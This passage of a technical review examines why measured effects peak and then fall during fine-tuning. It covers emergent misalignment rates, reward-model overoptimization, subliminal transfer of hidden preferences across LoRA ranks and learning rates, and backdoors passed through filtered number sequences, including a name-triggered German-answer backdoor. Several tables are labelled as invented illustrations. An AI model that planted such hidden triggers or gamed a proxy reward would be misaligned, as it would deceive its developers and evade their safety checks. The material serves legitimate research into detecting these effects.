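| Step | Coherent answers | Misaligned, of coherent answers | Misaligned, of all answers |
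|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 5% | 5.0% |
| 200 | 96% | 20% | 19.2% |
| 300 | 80% | 40% | 32.0% |
| 400 | 40% | 60% | 24.0% |
| 500 | 10% | 75% | 7.5% |

*Invented data, for illustration only.*

Between steps 300 and 400, the misaligned share of coherent answers grows by half, but the number of coherent answers halves, so the overall rate of misaligned answers drops by a quarter. At step 500, three in four coherent answers are misaligned, although a plot of the overall rate alone would make misalignment appear to peak at step 300 and mostly disappear by step 500.

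The rate among coherent answers is noisy when few answers are coherent. With 400 answers per checkpoint, only 40 would be coherent at step 500, which gives the 75% a standard error of about 7 points. The coherent answers may also be an unusual selection. Suppose a model gives 20 misaligned and 80 ordinary answers, and further training turns 60 of the ordinary ones into gibberish. The misaligned share of coherent answers rises from 20% to 50%, though the model still gives only 20 misaligned answers. Plotting c alongside both rates makes either problem visible.

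Nadaf found this kind of peak when steering the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by adding one of the reckless-speaker directions at three layers while the model answered questions. At a strength of 0.30, the added vector is 30% of the typical size of the model's activity. Nadaf collected 700 answers at each strength.

| Steering strength | Coherent answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100% | 0.3% |
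| 0.20 | 100% | 5.6% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 19.8% |
| 0.30 | 98.1% | 45.4% |
| 0.50 | 4.7% | 5.4% |

*Results from Nadaf. The misaligned share is an average over groups of prompts, so it can exceed the coherent share.*

At a strength of 0.50, the measured rate fell back to about its level at 0.20, but 87.4% of the answers that were still coherent were misaligned, a figure based on only about 33 answers. A random direction of the same size left 86.9% of answers coherent, so size alone doesn't explain the loss of coherence.

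This experiment varied steering without changing the weights. It shows that a coherence filter can create a large false recovery, but not that the filter explains any particular peak in training. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, saw a similar pattern when they took a misalignment direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another. Misalignment rose over a range of strengths, and then coherence dropped steeply. At the strength used in their main test, 3.55% of all answers were misaligned, compared with 4.92% of coherent answers. Fine-tuning could well behave the same way at high learning rates, but showing this would require measuring the share of coherent answers at every checkpoint.

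### Harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, followed harmfulness over five epochs of training on harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, each on five data sets:

- Alpaca, the collection of everyday instructions
- GSM8k, school mathematics problems with worked solutions
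- Science10k, science questions with reasoning
- ARC, multiple-choice science questions answered with a single letter
- BoolQ, reading questions answered "True" or "False"

The results are averages over four LoRA setups, each with a different combination of rank and adapted layers. After each epoch the models answered 1,840 harmful prompts, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled each answer safe or unsafe.

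Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as harmful as they had been before fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B, which had given unsafe answers to 27% of the prompts before fine-tuning, generally ended up safer. Only Llama-3.2-1B became more harmful on average. Accuracy on the training task kept rising for nearly all models and tasks, so the last checkpoint was usually the most accurate. A developer who picked it for accuracy would often get a safer model than one who stopped after the first epoch.

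These curves could partly explain why Qi et al. and Lyu et al. disagree about whether more epochs make a model more harmful. Comparing epochs one and five would show a decrease in most of these models but might not in Llama-3.2-1B.

After training on ARC or BoolQ, models often answered harmful prompts with a single letter or word, as they had learned to do in training. One model, asked how to destroy the evidence of a murder, replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard labeled the answer unsafe. At their most accurate ARC checkpoints, Qwen3-4B had a harmfulness score of 48.7% and Qwen3-8B 35.8%, up from 27.0% and 6.8% before fine-tuning. Both models' scores fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch on the two data sets. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read some of the answers and concluded that Llama Guard was scoring a loss of ability as a loss of safety.

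Incoherent output raises the measured rate here, whereas it lowered the rate under Nadaf's coherence filter. A model that becomes incoherent partway through training can therefore show a false peak under one judge and a false recovery under another.

The misread one-word answers don't explain the broader rise and fall, because Llama-3.1-8B also became less harmful over the later epochs of training on Alpaca, GSM8k and Science10k, where answers are longer. Harmfulness fell on all four collections of harmful prompts, but the recovery was more complete on some than on others. After training on GSM8k, the model ended well below its original harmfulness on one collection and above it on another.

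Results from a second judge, which checked whether the model had complied with the request, were more mixed. On Alpaca, its scores matched Llama Guard's more closely in larger models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the two scores often moved in opposite directions, with harmfulness falling between epochs one and five while compliance rose. The evidence for a real recovery is therefore stronger for the 8-billion-parameter models than for the smallest one.

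Vishnubhotla and colleagues leave the cause of the recovery open. One candidate is the learning rate, which started at 0.0002 and declined linearly over the run. Ignoring the short warm-up, the first two of five epochs deliver

1 − (3/5)² = 64%

of the summed learning rate, and the last three deliver 36%. Harmfulness therefore fell while the steps were getting smaller. Perhaps large steps disturb the model's refusals and small ones let it settle, in which case a constant learning rate would remove the recovery. If it came from repeating the data, a constant rate should leave it in place.

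It is also uncertain when the peak occurs. One epoch of GSM8k is about 467 steps at the usual batch size of 16, and Guo and colleagues found that full fine-tuning can eliminate most refusals within 25 steps. Refusals declined more slowly with LoRA, but harmfulness could still have peaked well before the first epoch ended.

A peak can also appear because the training data changes along the horizontal axis. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) selected harmless examples from the Dolly collection that were especially damaging to safety. Harmfulness peaked at about 50 to 100 examples, then gradually fell as more were added. The paper suggests that larger selections include more material unrelated to harmfulness. If so, the curve combines the effects of more training and milder data, and repeating the same 100 examples might not produce a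 fall. In the same paper, raising the learning rate instead increased harmfulness until it plateaued. Peaks that appear as the share of poisoned data rises are similarly hard to interpret, since changing the share also changes what the model learns from.

### A proxy pursued too far

The best-measured peak in language model training comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which predates the research on emergent misalignment. The paper studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model only approximates people's preferences, so training too hard for a high score can make the answers worse.

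Collecting enough human ratings to measure this precisely would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the gold reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and validate smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they then optimized GPT-3 models against a proxy, the gold reward rose at first and later fell.

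They measured the amount of optimization by

d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the optimized model and π₀ the original. In reinforcement learning without a penalty on KL divergence, the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps. That makes d roughly proportional to the number of steps, so a peak in d is also a peak in training time.

They also tested best-of-n sampling, which involves no training of the language model. It writes n answers, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The divergence then depends only on n:

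KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Setting the original model's gold reward to zero, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β are positive and differ between the two methods. This α is unrelated to LoRA's α. Roughly, α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide.

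For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at

d* = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, which reaches zero at

d* = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd*

In both cases the slope is positive before d* and negative after it, so d* is a peak. Best-of-n loses its entire gain at 2d*, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning loses its entire gain at e·d*, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

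With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, with invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak comes at d ≈ 4.5, a divergence of about 20. The location of this second peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest improvement in the proxy can move it a long way. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for every size of proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxy got larger, so larger proxies allowed more training before the gold reward started to fall.

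Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it also correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they expect it to fail very close to the original model. The two methods peaked at very different KL divergences, which is further evidence that KL divergence is not a common scale of strength across training methods.

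Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to the model producing answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers are usually better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may reward length without limit, and the model then keeps lengthening its answers beyond the length people prefer. Under the assumptions they analyze, simple random error in the proxy makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward but does not make it fall.

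Later work found the same shape without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula fit well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the amount of preference data. Its theory treats the amount of data and the distance the model may move as separate constraints.

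Supervised fine-tuning on bad advice has no reward model, but the training loss plays a comparable role. Gao and colleagues note that overfitting can count as a special case of the same problem, with the score on a finite set of examples as the proxy. This gives a reason to expect the quality of answers to new prompts to peak while the training loss keeps falling, but no particular reason to expect emergent misalignment to peak, because the training loss is not a proxy for misalignment on unrelated questions.

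### A broad change that gives way to a narrow one

Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a post from the research organization FAR.AI, proposed a cause specific to emergent misalignment. LoRA restricts what the model can change, so the general solution of strengthening a malicious character the model already represents may be easier to learn than the coding habit alone. At very low ranks the model would learn little of anything, and at very high ranks it could learn the narrow habit directly, so misalignment should be highest at middle ranks.

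Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. Loss on unseen insecure code fell steadily as the rank increased. Average misalignment started low, peaked at a rank of around 50, and fell again, as predicted, but the rates were only about 2%.

To see how much such rates can support, suppose each run gave 100 answers to each of eight questions, for 2,400 answers per rank over three seeds. If the answers are independent, the standard error of a 2% rate is

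√(0.02 × 0.98 / 2,400) ≈ 0.0029

or about 0.3 percentage points. With 18 ranks, some will be high by chance. If the true rate were 2% at every rank, the highest of the 18 measured rates would be about 2.5% on average and the lowest about 1.5%.

Differences between seeds make this worse, and sampling more answers doesn't reduce them. Suppose the true rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The standard error for each rank becomes

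√(1²/3 + 0.29²) ≈ 0.65 points

and for the difference between two ranks it is about 0.9 points. A drop from 2% to 1% would then be barely larger than its standard error. With half as much variation between seeds, it would be 1.7 standard errors, which is still not convincing. Variation of this size is plausible, since Drake and Eberstadt report rates of 3.4% and 5.1% for rank-32 adapters trained on insecure code in two of their own comparisons.

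The overall trend is better evidence than any one pair of ranks, because neighboring ranks would rarely rise and fall together by chance. Fitting one curve to all 54 runs would use that information. But several of the problems Cundy describes affect whole stretches of the curve, so averaging over ranks doesn't remove them. Most of the effect came from two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making a quick buck, and other questions showed different patterns. Models with a lower loss more often answered in code, which the judge tended to score as incoherent, and the coherence filter then removed those answers. That could lower the measured misalignment at high ranks even if the model's character didn't change. The five highest ranks also used 4-bit quantization, which stores the original weights less precisely.

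Drake and Eberstadt later tested ranks on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, with 800 answers per rank:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% |

*Misalignment after training on insecure code, from Drake and Eberstadt.*

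The drop from 10.4% to 1.3% is about eight standard errors if the answers are independent, too large to be explained by sampling error. Coherence improved over the same range, so a collapse in coherence can't explain the drop either. These results support the idea that more capacity favors the narrow solution, but misalignment did not peak at an intermediate rank, and even rank 1 was enough to make the model broadly misaligned. The prose figures are less reliable at high ranks, because only about 12% of answers at rank 64 were prose and the 3.1% rate corresponds to roughly three answers. The same test on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters gave rates of about 2% or less at every rank, so the pattern may be specific to the larger model. Researchers also dispute the role of rank in subliminal learning.

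Rank also differs from training time. Misalignment would fade during a run for this reason only if the model first became broadly misaligned and then replaced that change with the narrow habit. Drake and Eberstadt looked for this in full fine-tuning on insecure code and didn't find it. Misalignment stayed at or below 0.75% at every checkpoint, including step 11, when most answers were still prose. The rate of insecure code rose from 3.1% at step 11 to 13.9% by step 67. The model seems to have learned the narrow habit directly. Schreiber and Goldstein mostly saw the opposite order in their LoRA runs, with the coding habit first and broad misalignment later.

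Full fine-tuning may not be the limit that LoRA approaches as rank increases. LoRA moved the model's internal activity toward the misalignment direction at every rank tested, though less at higher ranks, while full fine-tuning moved it the other way. The training data matters too. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned, so extra capacity doesn't always lead to a narrow solution.

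### Telling the causes apart

Several of these explanations make different predictions about what happens after the peak.

| Cause | Share of coherent answers | Rate among coherent answers | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken output | Drops sharply | Stays high or keeps rising | The peak moves when the coherence cut-off changes |
| Judge error | May rise or fall | Unreliable | People who read the same answers see no peak |
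| Proxy pursued too far | Can stay high | Answer quality falls | The proxy reward keeps rising |
| Narrow habit replacing a broad change | Stays high | Misalignment falls | The narrow habit persists or strengthens |

The first two rows need no new training if the researchers saved the answers. They can plot the share of coherent answers, change the cut-off, and have people read a random sample from before, at and after the peak, including answers that the filter removed. Sorting answers by length and format also helps, since one-word replies and replies in code confused the judges.

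For a suspected proxy problem, the reward model can be retrained on the language model's current answers. Gao and colleagues worked out what should happen if this divides the training into k equal stretches, α and β stay the same, and the distances add up:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The slope is zero at k·e^(α/β − 1), so the peak is k times as far from the original model as before. If retraining the reward model doesn't delay the fall, the proxy is probably not the main cause.

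Researchers can test whether a narrow habit is replacing a broad change by using prompts increasingly unlike the training data, such as coding requests, technical questions and questions about personal life. If it is, misalignment should fade on the prompts least like the training data while the model keeps writing insecure code. If the insecure code fades too, the model may be losing the whole behavior, or the learning rate schedule may be responsible. Researchers could distinguish these two explanations by restarting from the checkpoint where the effect peaked, once with a constant learning rate and once with a declining one.

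## Effects confined to a range of learning rates

Comparing several setups at the same learning rate can also produce a peak. If each setup works best at a different rate, the results partly reflect which setup the shared rate happened to suit. This happened in research on subliminal learning, where two 2026 papers ran nearly the same experiment and drew opposite conclusions about LoRA rank.

### A peak over LoRA rank

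In June 2026, Nief and colleagues reported that subliminal learning rises and then falls as LoRA rank increases. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma 3-4B. Each student trained for three epochs, or about 455 steps, on 10,000 number sequences generated by a teacher model instructed in its system prompt to love an animal. Every student trained at a peak learning rate of 0.0002, with LoRA's α set equal to the rank r, so the scaling factor α/r was always 1. Most experiments used six data sets generated with different random seeds, which was a strength because the data seed affected the results much more than the training seed did.

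| Animal | Before training | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 15.4% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 10.6% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.6% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 21.4% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.2% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 46.3% | 37.1% | 10.3% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 10.3% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 35.3% | 71.9% | 6.5% |

*Share of a Qwen student's answers that contain the animal's name, from Nief and colleagues.*

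The paper's main text places the peaks for eagle and wolf at rank 64, so their exact positions are uncertain. Dolphin showed no effect at any rank, and full fine-tuning did not transfer the preferences. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. They suggested that at some ranks the student matches the teacher's numbers by adopting the preference entangled with them, while at other ranks it finds a different solution.

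Even at a single learning rate, the rank at which the wolf preference peaked also depended on the system prompt. With Qwen's default prompt, the peak was at rank 32. When both training and testing used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the peak was at rank 8, where 97.9% of answers contained "wolf".

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on 10,000 sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. When every rank used the same learning rate of 0.0002, transfer of the preference again rose and then fell as rank increased. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer instead fell steadily as rank increased.

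The contrast was larger with 25,800 examples. A student with a rank-1 adapter named cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Transfer also declined as rank increased for owl, dog and dolphin. Dolphin had not transferred at all in the earlier paper, and the larger data set may have contributed to the change along with the tuning.

### How a shared rate creates a false peak

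When α/r stays at 1, higher ranks need lower learning rates. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, explain this with a simplified version of Adam that moves every trained number by exactly the learning rate η at each step. LoRA's matrix A reduces a layer's n inputs to r numbers, which B combines into the outputs. The changes to A add up over the n inputs, so each of the r numbers soon grows to about ηn. Each entry of B then moves by η, and each output therefore changes by about

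r × η × ηn = η²rn

To keep this change the same size at every rank, η must be proportional to 1/√r. Quadrupling the rank means halving the learning rate, and going from rank 1 to rank 256 means dividing it by 16.

Chen and colleagues tested this by training several models at many ranks and learning rates, and the best rate fell with rank roughly as predicted. In some models, doubling the best rate badly degraded training or made it diverge. These tests measured how well the models learned the training task. Feng and colleagues found that the best rate for transferring a hidden preference also falls with rank.

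The invented example below shows how this creates a peak. The best learning rate halves each time the rank quadruples, and transfer at the best rate falls steadily as rank increases. Training at half or twice the best rate halves the transfer, and training at a quarter or four times the best rate cuts it to a sixteenth.

| Rank | Best rate | Transfer at best rate | Shared rate ÷ best rate | Transfer at shared rate of 0.0002 |
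|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 90% | 1/4 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 75% | 1/2 | 38% |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| 64 | 0.0001 | 40% | 2 | 20% |
| 256 | 0.00005 | 20% | 4 | 1% |

*Invented data, for illustration only.*

At the shared rate of 0.0002, rank 1 appears unable to learn the preference only because the rate is too low for it. Rank 16 looks best because 0.0002 is its best rate. A shared rate of 0.0004 would move the peak to rank 4, and 0.0001 would move it to rank 64. Repeating a rank comparison at a second learning rate is therefore a simple test for a false peak. Cundy's peak near rank 50 for insecure code would be worth testing in the same way.

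The same reasoning could explain why different animals peaked at different ranks. If eagle needs a higher learning rate than cat at every rank, a shared rate will suit eagle at a higher rank than it suits cat. Nief and colleagues instead proposed that some preferences show up in digits about which both teacher and student are unsure, and that learning these takes a higher rank. Tuning the rate for eagle at each rank would help separate the two explanations.

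Tuning the learning rate removed only the rising half of the curve. With 25,800 examples, students at rank 256 acquired little of the preference at any learning rate. At least part of the decline at high ranks therefore needs an explanation other than the choice of learning rate.

The choice of α also affects how misleading a shared learning rate is. Chen and colleagues found that the best rate hardly depends on rank when α is held constant, so that α/r shrinks as the rank grows. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) made α proportional to √r, which is between holding α constant and setting it equal to r. According to the theory, the best rate then falls only about 2.4-fold between ranks 8 and 256, compared with 5.7-fold when α equals r.

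Their students, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on 100,000 number sequences, all at a learning rate of 0.0001. Training multiplied the probability of the taught answer by a geometric average of about 48 at rank 8 and about 31 at rank 256. This curve is much flatter than the earlier one for Qwen2.5, though the model, the measure and the amount of data also differed.

*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) likewise attributes LoRA's apparent need for high learning rates to setting α too low. The problem extends beyond hidden preferences. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) retested ten LoRA methods and found that poorly chosen learning rates had created false advantages over plain LoRA.

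### Why high ranks need more unique data

Feng and colleagues propose that transfer is weaker at high ranks because a model with more freedom can memorize the number sequences one by one. A more restricted model has to find a simple change that accounts for many sequences at once, such as adopting the teacher's preference.

If so, other restrictions should also strengthen transfer. To test this, the researchers penalized large weights in high-rank adapters trained on 10,000 examples. Without a penalty, a rank-128 student never named cat. With one of two common penalties, it named cat about 80% of the time, compared with 62% for an ordinary rank-8 student. One of these penalties also concentrated nearly the whole update in about one direction per matrix, although the adapter could still use 128. This is good evidence for the explanation because the rank did not change. The comparison is less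 complete than the main one, since the unpenalized students were trained at only two learning rates and with one seed.

Adding new examples should have a similar effect, because each one makes the data harder to memorize without complicating a general solution. The researchers trained on 10,000 examples for three epochs, 25,800 for two, and 500,000 for one. With 10,000 examples, only students with the lowest ranks acquired the preference for cats. With 500,000, students at every rank tested acquired it strongly, with little difference between ranks, and so did a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning produced a preference for dogs only with a million examples.

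Larger data sets also meant more training steps, about 7,600 for the largest compared with about 780 for the middle one. To separate the effect of more data from that of more steps, the researchers trained students on the same 10,000 examples for 40 epochs, or about 6,100 steps. The students could reproduce their training sequences within a few epochs, and they soon stopped getting better at predicting new ones. Their preference for cats kept rising slowly, so repetition had some effect. But after 40 epochs, the higher-rank students still had a weaker preference for cats than those trained on 25,800 unique examples for about an eighth as many steps. The summed learning rate therefore can't measure fine-tuning strength on its own here, because the amount of unique data also matters.

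Plain stochastic gradient descent gave a similar result. The researchers trained rank-8 students for 4,500 steps, either on 100,000 unique examples or on 10,000 examples repeated 30 times. They used a learning rate of 3, which is 15,000 times the 0.0002 they used with AdamW. The preference transferred only from the unique examples, whereas with AdamW it transferred even from the repeated ones. The transfer with plain gradient descent contradicts a claim by Blank and colleagues that subliminal learning requires an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. The amount of data plain gradient descent needs is less certain, because Nief and colleagues found that it worked about as well as AdamW with only 10,000 examples.

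The result for full fine-tuning has some independent support. Amjith and colleagues fully fine-tuned two student models on 100,000 sequences from a teacher model that favored cats, then used the students to interpret prompts for an image generator. For the prompt "My favorite animal.", the share of images showing a cat rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 10 points for LoRA students.

Full fine-tuning needs less data to transfer a teacher's preference if the preference comes from a vector added to the teacher's internal activity instead of a system prompt. Feng and colleagues found that 10,000 examples from such a teacher were enough for full fine-tuning, and that rank made no difference to the LoRA students. Subliminal learning is therefore not an artifact of LoRA, although LoRA transfers a preference far more readily than full fine-tuning when the data set is small and the preference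 comes from a prompt.

The amount of data can also produce something like a threshold response. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a backdoor that made it answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student on 4.5 million number sequences sampled from this teacher. The student did not answer in French until it had seen about 3.4 million examples. Its rate of French answers to prompts with female names reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% two checkpoints later, at the end of training. With only one student, it is unclear whether that fall would happen again.

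The effect may appear to start late partly because the researchers always took the model's most likely token, which hides a growing tendency toward French until French becomes the most likely choice. In some of their other runs, the probability of a French answer rose relative to that of an English one, but no French answers appeared.

### Preferences that transfer only within a window

Cloud and colleagues reported that preferences for kangaroos and leopards do not transfer in Qwen2.5-7B. Feng and colleagues retested both with rank-1 adapters and a tuned learning rate. The preference for leopards did not transfer reliably at any rate. The preference for kangaroos transferred strongly with both training seeds, and so did preferences for frogs and rabbits, which they tested with one seed each. These three preferences needed a higher learning rate than those for cats, owls or dogs, and transferred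 only within a narrow range of rates. Researchers who trained only at a rate suited to cats could easily have concluded that these three don't transfer.

The upper end of such a range is hard to interpret. At high enough learning rates, students begin to produce repeated numbers or broken text, and the researchers excluded any rate at which less than 90% of a student's answers were prose. The range may therefore end where the student stops reliably writing prose, and a student that could still do so might never lose the preference. In that case, the range would not strictly be a learning-rate window.

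The lower end of the range of learning rates may depend on how long the students trained. Each student in the comparison trained for only two epochs, and in the 40-epoch runs the preference for cats was still rising long after the second epoch. Some students trained at rates below the range might acquire the preference with more training. Training them for longer at the same rates, preferably on new examples, would show whether the lower limit comes from the learning rate itself or only from the length of the run.

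Developers often choose the learning rate with the lowest held-out (validation) loss, which would miss the effect for owl and dog. Their lowest-loss rates were below the range in which the preference transferred, so students trained at those rates showed little transfer at any rank. The cat and dolphin preferences still transferred at rates chosen this way.

Tuning the learning rate for the lowest loss would help a developer, because the resulting model would have little of the hidden preference. It could mislead a researcher who is checking whether the data is safe, because even after a clean result at that rate, another developer who trained on the same data at a higher rate could end up with a model that has a strong preference for owls.

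The relationship between loss and transfer also depends on the kind of data. Feng and colleagues studied a variant in which the teacher answers ordinary instructions and the researchers remove answers that refer to the thing it prefers. With this data, choosing the learning rate by held-out loss gave mostly the same results as choosing it by transfer.

Some apparent failures to transfer may come from measuring only the taught answer. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training changed the probability of 30 possible answers, such as 30 colors. In 678 of 900 cases, an answer other than the taught one gained the most. In one experiment, the teacher model favored vermilion, a shade of red. The student's log-probability for "red" rose by 10.9 nats relative to a control student, but its log-probability for "vermilion" rose by only 0.16, so measuring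 "vermilion" alone would have shown almost no transfer.

All of these students trained at rank 8 and a learning rate of 0.0002, so it is unknown whether they would give the taught answer more often at other settings. Feng and colleagues noticed that many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favorite animal in one word, yet mentioned the taught animal when answering everyday questions. Using only one of these measures could therefore make the range of learning rates that produce the effect look narrower than it is.

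### Choosing the rate by the outcome

For each rank, Feng and colleagues reported the learning rate that produced the most transfer. This is a reasonable way to test whether a preference can transfer at all, but it overstates how much would transfer in ordinary use. It also favors results that are high by chance, as picking the highest of Cundy's 18 ranks would. For several animals, they measured transfer at each learning rate with 40 answers from a single student. If the student's true probability of naming the animal were 10% at each of six learning rates, the highest of the six measurements would average about 16%.

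Small differences between neighboring ranks could arise this way, but a gap between 87% and 3% can't, especially since that test used 1,000 answers per student. A better method is to choose the learning rate with one set of seeds and measure transfer with another. The researchers partly did this in some experiments by repeating the best setting with more seeds.

Repeating only the training would miss some of the variation, because Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the data mattered more. The general decline with rank appeared for four animals and is fairly certain for data sets of this size. The exact limits of the windows for frogs, rabbits and kangaroos are much less certain and could change with new data sets.

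### Peaks that remain after tuning

A peak over rank can remain even after the learning rate is tuned. Feng and colleagues also repeated the French backdoor experiment with students trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on about 90,000 number sequences. With the learning rate tuned at each rank, the share of French answers rose from ranks 1 and 2 to a plateau at ranks 3 to 8, then fell from rank 32 onward. Full fine-tuning did not transfer the backdoor at any learning rate, even though those students matched the teacher's number predictions as well as the LoRA students did.

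The proposed explanation is that a backdoor is more complicated than a favorite animal, because the student must learn both a behavior and the condition that triggers it. An adapter with too low a rank may be unable to represent the combination. The researchers had to keep about three of the strongest directions in the teacher's own adapter to preserve its full preference for French over English. But they used only one teacher, whose adapter had rank 8, so the best rank for the student might depend on the teacher's rank instead. Transfer was also still rising when training ended, so some ranks may have been further along than others.

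Dubiński and colleagues, who designed this experiment, had found that its results were very sensitive to the adapter settings. With rank-8 adapters on the attention layers alone, three students answered in French on 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% of prompts with female names. With rank-8 adapters on all layers, the share never exceeded 1%, and with rank-1 adapters on all layers it was 3.5%. They took this as a sign that transfer weakens as the number of trainable weights grows. Their main recipe used a learning rate of 0.0001. If the other configurations used it too, some of the difference could be because that learning rate suited one configuration better than the others.

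Feng and colleagues found another peak when they varied a penalty on moving away from the original model. From existing collections of better and worse answers, they selected examples that a prompt about loving owls made more likely. They then trained a small model on these examples with direct preference optimization, in which a constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 made the model write about owls more often, but raising it to 0.64 undid some or all of that increase. The researchers tuned the learning rate at each value of β, so a shared rate can't explain this peak. The model's accuracy on unseen pairs of answers kept improving at 0.64, so the drop in writing about owls did not come from a general failure to learn.

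The clearest evidence on what causes a real peak comes from a much smaller network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The teacher learns to recognize digits but also has three extra outputs that the task doesn't use. A student with the same starting weights then trains only to match those three outputs on images of random noise, and it learns to classify digits even though its training images contain none. With the learning rate tuned for each setting, the student's accuracy rose with LoRA rank, peaked at ranks 8 to 64, and then fell.

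In this network, accuracy rises and then falls with student rank for different reasons. When Feng and colleagues restricted the teacher's update to a given rank, students stopped improving at about that rank, and with a rank-1 teacher the lowest-rank students did as well as any. The rise therefore depends on how complicated the teacher's update is. The fall depends mostly on the amount of training. With enough noise images, accuracy leveled off at around rank 16 instead of falling, and training a restricted teacher's students for five times as many steps removed part of the decline at the highest ranks.

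## Effects that peak at a middle share of harmful training data

In subliminal learning, larger data sets made a teacher's preference transfer more reliably, but every example in them came from the teacher. Outside such experiments, harmful examples usually arrive mixed with ordinary ones. A researcher can then describe the amount of harmful data by the number of harmful examples or by their share of the training set, and changing either may also change the number of steps. With a fixed batch size and number of epochs, it is impossible to change only one of the three:

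| Change to the data | Number of harmful examples | Their share | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add clean examples to a fixed harmful set | Same | Falls | Rise |
| Swap clean examples for harmful ones | Rises | Rises | Same |
| Enlarge the data set at a fixed mix | Rises | Same | Rise |

Clarke and colleagues found cases where the behavior first gets stronger as the harmful share of the training data falls, even though clean data would be expected to dilute the effect of harmful data.

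### A backdoor that needs clean data

Clarke and colleagues created poisoned examples by telling Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and having it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The same model, without the instruction, wrote clean lists for users with other names or no name. A format check removed everything except lists of integers, so no training example contained a German word. The researchers trained student models on the lists for ten epochs, then asked each one ten everyday questions, five times each, with and without the name Michael.

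A student model trained on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. When trained on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones, the student gave German answers to 72.0% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. The researchers call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

The larger data set also meant 8,210 training steps instead of about 400. To control for this, the researchers trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for 8,210 steps, and the rate stayed at 0%. Using 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones gave at most 4.0% in any run. Repetition wasn't necessary for the effect, since students that saw 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists only once, over about the same number of steps, reached 84.0%.

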